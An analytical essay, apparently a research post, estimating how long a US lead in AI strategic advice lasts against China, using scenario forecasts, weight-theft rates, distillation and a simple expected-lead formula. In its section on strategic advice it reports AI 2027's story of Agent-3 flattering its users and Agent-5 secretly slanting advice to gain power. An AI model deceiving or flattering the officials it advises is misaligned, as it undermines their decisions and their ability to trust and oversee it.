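Several of these authors would benefit from the policies their work supports. Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, penalties for distillation and government help in selling American AI abroad, all of which would hurt its competitors or bring it customers. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI. Wang was at the time running Scale AI, the Pentagon contractor that built Thunderforge. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that takes donations, according to its *About Us* page. It now argues for a slowdown, and its story of a disastrous race makes that policy more attractive.

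### The theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese spies have been collecting OpenBrain's research methods for years. Stealing weights is harder, and China's leaders expect to manage it only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that they may not be able to steal.

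In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence agencies decide not to steal OpenBrain's Agent-1 and wait for a more advanced model. By January 2027, Agent-2 has tripled the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, and the company has not released it. About 250 researchers and officials know what it can do, and several of the researchers are spies.

The theft takes place in February. The attackers use an insider's password to take control of about 25 servers. They get the encryption keys through a *side channel*, meaning information that leaks from the way a chip operates. Each server then sends out about 4% of the file, roughly 100 gigabytes, in a couple of minutes. The theft takes less than two hours in total. A monitoring program detects the unusual traffic too late to stop it.

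DeepCent needs about a month to get the stolen model running well on its mix of chips. By August it is two months behind, and in one of the story's two endings it is three months behind by November. The theft has therefore cut the lag by three or four months.

But the gap in ability has probably grown. In the scenario, AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in the year before the theft, so a six-month lag equals 9 to 18 months of work at the pace of humans without AI. The factor is 10 by June and 25 by August, so a two-month lag then equals 20 to 50 months. China has less computing power and weaker AI researchers than OpenBrain, so even with Agent-2 it moves at less than half OpenBrain's speed.

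### Why China steals only one model

AI 2027 has China steal Agent-2 but not Agent-3 or Agent-4. When readers asked why, one author replied that the choice had been a toss-up, made partly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much slower. In the story, OpenBrain closes most of its fast outside connections, so copying Agent-3's 10 terabytes would take more than three months, which corresponds to a limit of about 10 megabits per second. China could still try a larger operation with people inside the data centre, but American intelligence agencies expect to detect it in advance.

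The scenario also assumes that another theft would not be worthwhile, since China is only two or three months behind. This is less convincing because, by the scenario's own figures, those months contain years of ordinary progress, so a second theft would be worth more than the first. A better argument against a second theft is that, at that pace, a model that took three months to copy would be badly out of date when it arrived.

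An outside reviewer of the draft thought China would probably have stolen the weights again. The reviewer had become less confident that limits on outgoing data would prevent theft, because developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning and a thief might be able to compress what a model had learned. OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so two thefts would take most of them.

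Another objection was that China could copy the models by training on their answers. The reviewer agreed that the security forecast had left out one version of this, in which a thief distils only what a model gained from reinforcement learning, and thought including it would make a moderate difference. In the story, OpenBrain also sells a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public from July 2027, but DeepCent doesn't seem to distil it. This looks like the scenario's biggest omission, because real Chinese companies were allegedly collecting millions of Claude's answers a year before the date of the fictional theft.

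### What counts as secure

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, adapts RAND's five levels. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of resisting the matching class of attacker for two months. This is a weaker standard than it sounds. If such an attacker tried in every two-month period, and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the company would keep its weights safe for a full year with probability

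0.95⁶ ≈ 74%.

Over two years the figure falls to 54%. A company could also meet the standard and lose its model in the third month, and RAND's class 4 attackers may spend a year on one operation. Two months is a sensible period for a commercial model that its developer will soon replace, but it is too short for a model that a government hopes to keep to itself for a year.

For research methods, Dean imagines writing down the past month's most useful discoveries in 10 kilobytes of text. A secure company loses no more than one kilobyte of this, about half a page. Dean says stealing this text takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but the two terabytes Dean gives for a model is two billion times as large as one kilobyte.

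In the forecast, about 2,000 employees of the leading American company have access to such secrets in 2026, and 20 of them (1%) are leaking those secrets. Dean started from a rate of 0.5%, based on the share of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. Security professionals polled anonymously at workshops were in strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. They may be right, but people who attend workshops on AI security are likely to worry about it more than most.

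Aschenbrenner had argued a year earlier that laboratories should protect their research methods first. He thought losing GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, but that laboratories were already developing the methods behind much more powerful systems and their defences could barely stop amateurs. His point about GPT-4 has held up well, since anyone can now download a better model. It is still unknown whether states have stolen many research methods. The one big conviction, Linwei Ding's, concerned chips and data centres.

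### China's chips and China's companies

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain partly because it has half as much computing power, which is a generous assumption. China's supply doubles in the year to mid-2026, and Huawei provides more than half of the increase, with two million chips. The American official in charge of export controls said that Huawei could make at most 200,000 in all of 2025. The scenario partly offsets this overestimate by underestimating smuggling. It has smugglers bring in the equivalent of about 450,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips that year, whereas SemiAnalysis estimates that around a million similar chips have been smuggled to date.

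A more serious problem is that in the story, one company is using nearly all of China's chips by August 2027. China's government begins merging the country's AI research in mid-2026 and builds a huge data centre for DeepCent beside a nuclear power station. In reality, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still release competing models, and each has only a share of China's chips. If the Chinese government did combine these companies, the lag might shrink without any theft.

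Anthropic thinks limited computing power is the main constraint on Chinese AI companies. Its essay cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that China keeps up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, and that the United States could lead by 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped these practices. An American model released in 2028 would then have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030.

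The United States has since restricted remote access to chips, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, but the best Chinese open-weight model was still only about three months behind on 3 December. The larger lead also depends on distillation being very valuable, which nobody outside the companies can measure. The essay doesn't discuss the theft of weights, though a state would have more reason to steal them if it could no longer buy a model's answers.

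### Sabotage and agreements

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that any state could safely enjoy a large lead. They expect states to sabotage any project that threatened to let a rival dominate them, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In *AI 2027*, both sides attack each other's projects, with limited success. One of its authors later said that the team had not explored such attacks enough, and that the story could change a lot if attack turned out to be easier than defence.

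Once trained, a secret AI adviser is hard to sabotage this way, because it could run on four servers in a ministry basement and a rival might never find them.

*AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms the best people at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The plan includes a verified agreement to ban runaway self-improvement by AI (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) and spreads power across companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Governments would see how everyone used computing power, and outsiders would learn how companies train their models (*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*). This disclosure would leave fewer research methods for spies to steal.

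Under the agreement, called Plan A, the two governments would still have to agree on who stays ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan skips this bargaining, and that a shared fear of disaster doesn't settle a dispute over relative power. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* lists four other plans, B, C, D and S, the last of which is a shutdown. A defender of Plan A argued that even a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little while everyone else's AI kept improving slowly. But inspectors looking for projects of that size could easily miss the 32 chips that an AI adviser needs.

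### The assumptions in December 2026

| Assumption | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China is six months behind in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Estimates that summer ranged from about three to eight months | Roughly borne out |
| Pentagon makes direct deals with AI companies (*AI 2027*) | Four companies had contracts by July 2025 | Borne out, early |
| A company withholds a model with dangerous skills (*AI 2027*) | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Borne out, early |
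| China merges its AI research in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Its companies still compete | Contradicted |
| Leading laboratory reaches level 3 in 2026 (*AI 2027*) | No public proof either way | Untested |
| China steals frontier weights in February 2027 (*AI 2027*) | No confirmed theft so far | Untested |
| Spies take research methods (*Situational Awareness*) | No confirmed large case | Untested |
| States sabotage a rival's AI project (*Superintelligence Strategy*) | No publicly known case | Untested |
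| Chinese companies are giving up open release (*2028*) | Moonshot and Z.ai have published their best models since | Contradicted |
| A 12–24 month lead is possible by 2028 (*2028*) | No sign of it yet | Untested |
| Washington and Beijing agree to slow down (*AI 2040*) | They have talked, but not agreed to this | Untested |

Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, also predicted in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that hacking would alarm governments before any other AI skill, as it did in 2026. He expected open models to stay a year or two behind the leading companies' AIs. This was wrong, at least for the models those companies sell, where measured lags run from about two to ten months. It also fits poorly with the scenario itself, in which an open-weight model matches OpenBrain's late-2025 product by early 2026.

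The AI Futures Project has changed its mind about timing more than once. Notes added to *AI 2027* explain that the project considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but thought a later date more likely than not. In July 2025 it pushed its median forecast for a superhuman programmer back by a year and a half. In 2026 it reported that AI programming had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander credits the project with predicting the rapid takeover of coding agents in early 2026, though he is not a neutral judge.

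If AI speeds up research less than it does in the story, a two-month lag remains a fairly small gap in ability. A stolen model also stays useful for longer, which makes a slow second theft more worthwhile.

### Which scenarios include strategic advice

Most of these authors say little about using a lead in AI to get better advice. Aschenbrenner focuses on military power, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus on deterrence. Anthropic writes about hacking, autonomous weapons, surveillance and research. It expects a large lead to help the United States bargain with China by making the country stronger, not by giving its negotiators a better adviser.

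*AI 2027* is the exception. In June 2027, Agent-3 starts advising OpenBrain on how to divide its resources and handle the government. It does well on short-term decisions, but it tells people what they want to hear, which makes it less useful when results are hard to judge. In the more hopeful ending, the President consults a later model, Safer-3, about geopolitics from February 2028. Its 400,000 copies prepare reports on the hundred questions officials are most likely to ask. At a summit that June, some American delegates wear earpieces to hear advice from Safer-3's successor, while the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent's model on laptops. China's adviser is slightly worse, but the Americans are never the only side with good advice for long.

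In the other ending, the American adviser, Agent-5, has its own goals. It wins every wargame and becomes indispensable to senior officials, then quietly slants its advice to gain power. A state in that position would be better off if it had never had a lead in AI advice.

In the story, AI also gives good advice only after it has taken over programming and most AI research. Alexander lists forecasting that is somewhat better than the best humans' as one of superintelligence's inventions. But AI roughly matched superforecasters on ordinary questions by July 2026, and an American military command had already used Claude during a war. States are therefore getting useful advice while people still do much of the AI research. A rival a few months behind at this stage has a much smaller gap to close than DeepCent had in August 2027.

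## Estimating how long an advisory lead lasts

*AI 2027* sets its theft in one month and follows the consequences. A government deciding how much to spend on security needs the average length of the lead over all the months in which a theft might happen. A short formula gives that average and shows how the risk of theft interacts with the rival's other ways of catching up.

### The formula

Suppose the rival would match the leader's AI adviser after L months without stealing anything, whether through research, purchase, distillation or an open-weight release. Suppose also that a theft could succeed at any time, at a constant rate of r per month. The lead ends at whichever comes first. The chance that it still exists after t months is e^(−rt) until month L, when it drops to zero. Adding up these chances over time gives the average length of the lead:

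expected lead = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rL)) ÷ r.

The inputs in this table are only illustrative.

| Theft rate per month | L = 6 months | L = 12 months | Rival never catches up without theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 months | 4.5 months | 5 months |
| 5% | 5.2 months | 9.0 months | 20 months |

Cutting the theft rate from 20% to 5% a month adds 1.7 months to the lead if the rival would otherwise catch up in six months, and 4.5 months if it would otherwise need twelve. Security therefore extends the lead more when the other routes are slow. Slowing those routes helps only if nobody has stolen the model by then. The chance that the model has not been stolen after 12 months is 9% at a theft rate of 20% a month and 55% at 5%.

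### Three cases with rough inputs

For a model on general sale, L depends on whether the rival is willing to rent it. Renting through a reseller takes only days, but a rival that insists on running a model itself has to wait for a comparable open-weight one, which has taken about two to ten months. *How far behind are open models?*, the comparison of 17 benchmarks, measured this wait and found that it had been growing since January 2025. The true average may be longer, because the paper could count only scores that open models had already reached. That leaves out the slowest waits, which are still going on.

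For a withheld model, the best guide to L is Mythos Preview. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match it a little under nine months after its April announcement. The uncertainty ranges for the two companies ran from 6.6 to 12.5 months, and the range for Chinese models as a group reached 14.4 months. The real figure may be near the short end. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released seven months after Mythos Preview, matched Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Fable 5.1 scores above scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. But Artificial Analysis's main index tends to overrate Chinese models. It put the original Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind, while Epoch's put it about five months behind.

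Nobody has measured the monthly theft rate, r. A laboratory that met the standard in *AI 2027*'s security forecast, a 95% chance of resisting an attacker for two months, would face a rate of about 2.6% from that class of attacker, so 1–3% seems reasonable for strong security. For ordinary security the table uses 5–20%, which means a 45–91% chance of theft within a year. The lack of any public case hardly narrows this range. If one theft in ten became public, the chance of no public case in three years would be 84% at the lower rate and 49% at the higher one.

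| Case | L | Theft rate per month | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| On general sale, rival rents it | 1 week (3 days to 2 weeks) | 10% (5–20%) | 1 week (3 days to 2 weeks) |
| On general sale, rival wants its own copy | 6 months (2–10) | 10% (5–20%) | 4.5 months (1.6–7.9) |
| Withheld, ordinary security | 9 months (7–14) | 10% (5–20%) | 5.9 months (3.8–10.1) |
| Withheld, strong security | 9 months (7–14) | 2% (1–3%) | 8.2 months (6.3–13.1) |

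The two withheld cases assume that nobody else sells a comparable model in the meantime. All the figures count from the day the model goes on sale or, if it is withheld, from the day the leader's government starts using it. If a government got a commercial model before its release, its lead would be longer by those months.

The length of the lead also varies widely around the average. With ordinary security, a leader that withholds its model has a 26% chance of losing its lead within three months and a 41% chance of keeping it for the full nine months. If it doesn't notice thefts, it will always believe it has nine months, and on average it will spend about three of them wrongly thinking it is ahead.

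### Repeated thefts and spies already inside

The formula treats a theft as the end of the lead, but the leader keeps improving its models. Suppose it gains two points a month on some test of strategic skill, and the rival's own models trail by nine months, or 18 points. A theft closes the gap, but the stolen copy then falls two points behind each month. After nine months, the rival's own models have caught up with the copy and the gap is back to 18 points. A single theft therefore halves the average gap over those nine months and has no effect after that, unless the rival has used the stolen model to speed up its own research.

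If thieves can strike again at the same rate, the rival's best model is as old as the last theft, up to a maximum of nine months. That model's average age is again (1 − e^(−rL)) ÷ r, or 5.9 months with ordinary security. When the leader keeps releasing better models, the formula therefore gives the rival's average lag.

A rival also needs time to get a stolen model working. If that takes a month, as in *AI 2027*, the average lead with ordinary security rises from 5.9 to 6.5 months.

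The assumption of a constant theft rate is more doubtful, because a spy who has already broken into the laboratory can take a new model on its first day. If there is a 25% chance of this, and the usual rate applies otherwise, the average lead falls from 5.9 to 4.5 months. The lead would also shrink if the model sat on the developer's servers for months before any official used it, because thieves could steal it in that time.

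### How the routes affect each other

The formula also assumes that L and r are independent, but the routes to a better model overlap. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an account from people in the Chinese AI industry, which the author could not verify. A leading American laboratory might pay a supplier about $10 million for expert-labelled training data, with one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese companies can then allegedly buy part of the same data for $1–2 million and train on it. They may also distil a model trained on the full set.

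On this account, being "months behind" mostly means waiting for the exclusive period to end, buying the data and training on it. If the exclusive period lasts one or two months and training takes three, L would be four or five months. Keeping the finished model secret would not lengthen L unless the laboratory also stopped its suppliers from reselling the data. AI Proem warns that the account leaves out a lot of engineering, such as Moonshot's work on generating its own training data.

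Closing one route can also push a rival towards another. Suppose American companies stopped selling their strongest models, and this lengthened L from 9 to 12 months because Chinese companies had less to distil. With a theft rate of 10%, the average lead would grow from 5.9 to 7.0 months. But a rival that can't buy a model's answers has more reason to steal the model. If the theft rate rose to 15%, the average lead would be only 5.6 months, slightly shorter than if sales had continued. If strong security kept the theft rate at 2%, stopping sales would lengthen the average lead from 8.2 to 10.7 months.

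### What a month is worth when progress speeds up

A lead of the same number of months gives a bigger advantage when AI improves faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the *pretraining loss* of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the 13 models in that data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A rival four months behind would have trailed by 0.007 at the old pace and would trail by 0.052 at the new one. At the new pace, a rival trailing by 0.007 would be only 17 days behind.

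But a lead in strategic advice has probably not become seven times as valuable, because loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives the same reason for not relying on loss alone. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability measures, including Epoch's index, do not show the break seen in the loss data. To explain this mismatch, METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

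The faster fall in loss may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It also mentions a concern that the sudden change is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss, though its author doubts this.

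Capability scores give a smaller figure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, measured on the company's internal version of Epoch's index. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. At that pace, a nine-month lead equals about 22 points, compared with about 11 at the previous year's pace.

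Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound, since better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. If so, each month of lead would keep gaining value. A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) disagrees. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Neither has sped up twice, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. In that case, Chinese companies might get it later still, and the gap in points would first widen and then shrink.

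Outsiders can't easily estimate how long an advisory lead lasts, partly because AI companies worry about helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures let competitors see more clearly where OpenAI stands.

### If the leader slows down

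A leader may slow down for safety, as Anthropic's chief executive has urged. The effect on its lead depends on how much of the rival's progress relies on the leader's. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, divide China's AI capability into two parts. The *homegrown* part comes from Chinese chips, researchers and data. The *US-derived* part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, help from American models, espionage and staff who return from American companies.

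Suppose both countries are improving at the same pace and China is six months behind. A share s of China's progress depends on America's and slows down with it, while the rest continues as before. If America slows to a fraction f of its old pace, then each month China makes up

(1 − s) × (1 − f) months of progress at the old pace.

| Share of China's progress that depends on America's | Time to close a six-month gap if America halves its pace | If America stops |
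|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 60 months | 30 months |

*America First*, an essay written after the release of Kimi K3, argues that if the derived share is large, the United States could slow down for years without losing its lead or needing a treaty. It adds that American companies could also preserve their lead by slowing public releases of new capabilities more than their internal progress.

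The table is probably too optimistic for the leader, because it assumes that copying slows down as soon as the leader does. A rival six months behind still has a lot to learn from models already on sale, and it can keep distilling them while their developer pauses. Copying could therefore close most of the gap quickly even if the derived share is 80%. The rival's dependence on copying would matter more once it had caught up. Epoch AI argues that copying mainly helps a company catch up, and that the company needs its own innovations to overtake. So a slowdown would protect the leader fairly well against being overtaken, but not against losing its lead. It would protect the lead better if the leader also kept its best models off the market.

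Nobody has measured the split between homegrown and derived capability. *America First* mentions a rough personal estimate by the AI researcher Gavin Leech, but says it is unclear how confident Leech would be in it, and calls for a proper metric. scaling01 looked for the date when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally and found that China had been progressing faster than the US since about August to October 2025. That might mark the start of large-scale distillation, but the cause could also be luck, or that catching up is easier than leading.

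Two published figures allow a very rough guess at the size of the derived part:

- Epoch AI thinks distillation is worth several times a company's computing power. If the factor is four, then at the historical rate of progress in algorithms, a company without distillation would need 16 months of better methods to make up for it. It could also buy more chips, so the real delay would be shorter.
- Anthropic's forecast of a 12–24 month American lead without distillation and chip loopholes, instead of a few months with them, implies that the two together are worth somewhere between 9 and 21 months to China. The figure leaves out espionage and returning staff.

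Other evidence shows that copying is common, but not how much it contributes. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that Chinese organisations are finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output. An article in War on the Rocks argues that China, with 15% of the world's high-end AI computing power to America's three-quarters, has too little for the trial and error needed to discover frontier capabilities by itself.

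However, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who see no evidence that Moonshot distilled its model and who credit its technical innovations. According to an article from the think tank CEPA, China will reach advanced AI whatever the United States does, probably within a few years. These views are compatible with a derived share of either one-fifth or four-fifths, so a government planning a slowdown should check that its plan works at both.

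### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the withheld model with ordinary security, whose average lead is 5.9 months, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| When somebody sells a comparable model | After 2 months, or not within 9 | 1.8 or 5.9 months |
| Time the rival needs without theft | 7 to 14 months | 5.0 to 7.5 months |
| Theft rate per month | 20% to 1% | 4.2 to 8.6 months |
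| Chance that a spy is already inside | 50% to none | 3.0 to 5.9 months |
| Time to get a stolen copy working | None to 2 months | 5.9 to 7.0 months |

The theft rate has the widest effect and the least evidence behind it, but its importance depends on the first row. If a comparable model goes on sale after two months, as Fable 5 did after Mythos Preview, cutting the theft rate from 10% to 2% lengthens the average lead by only about four days. If the rival would otherwise need 14 months, the same cut adds 4.7 months. Better security therefore lengthens a government's lead substantially only if the government also keeps comparable models off the market.
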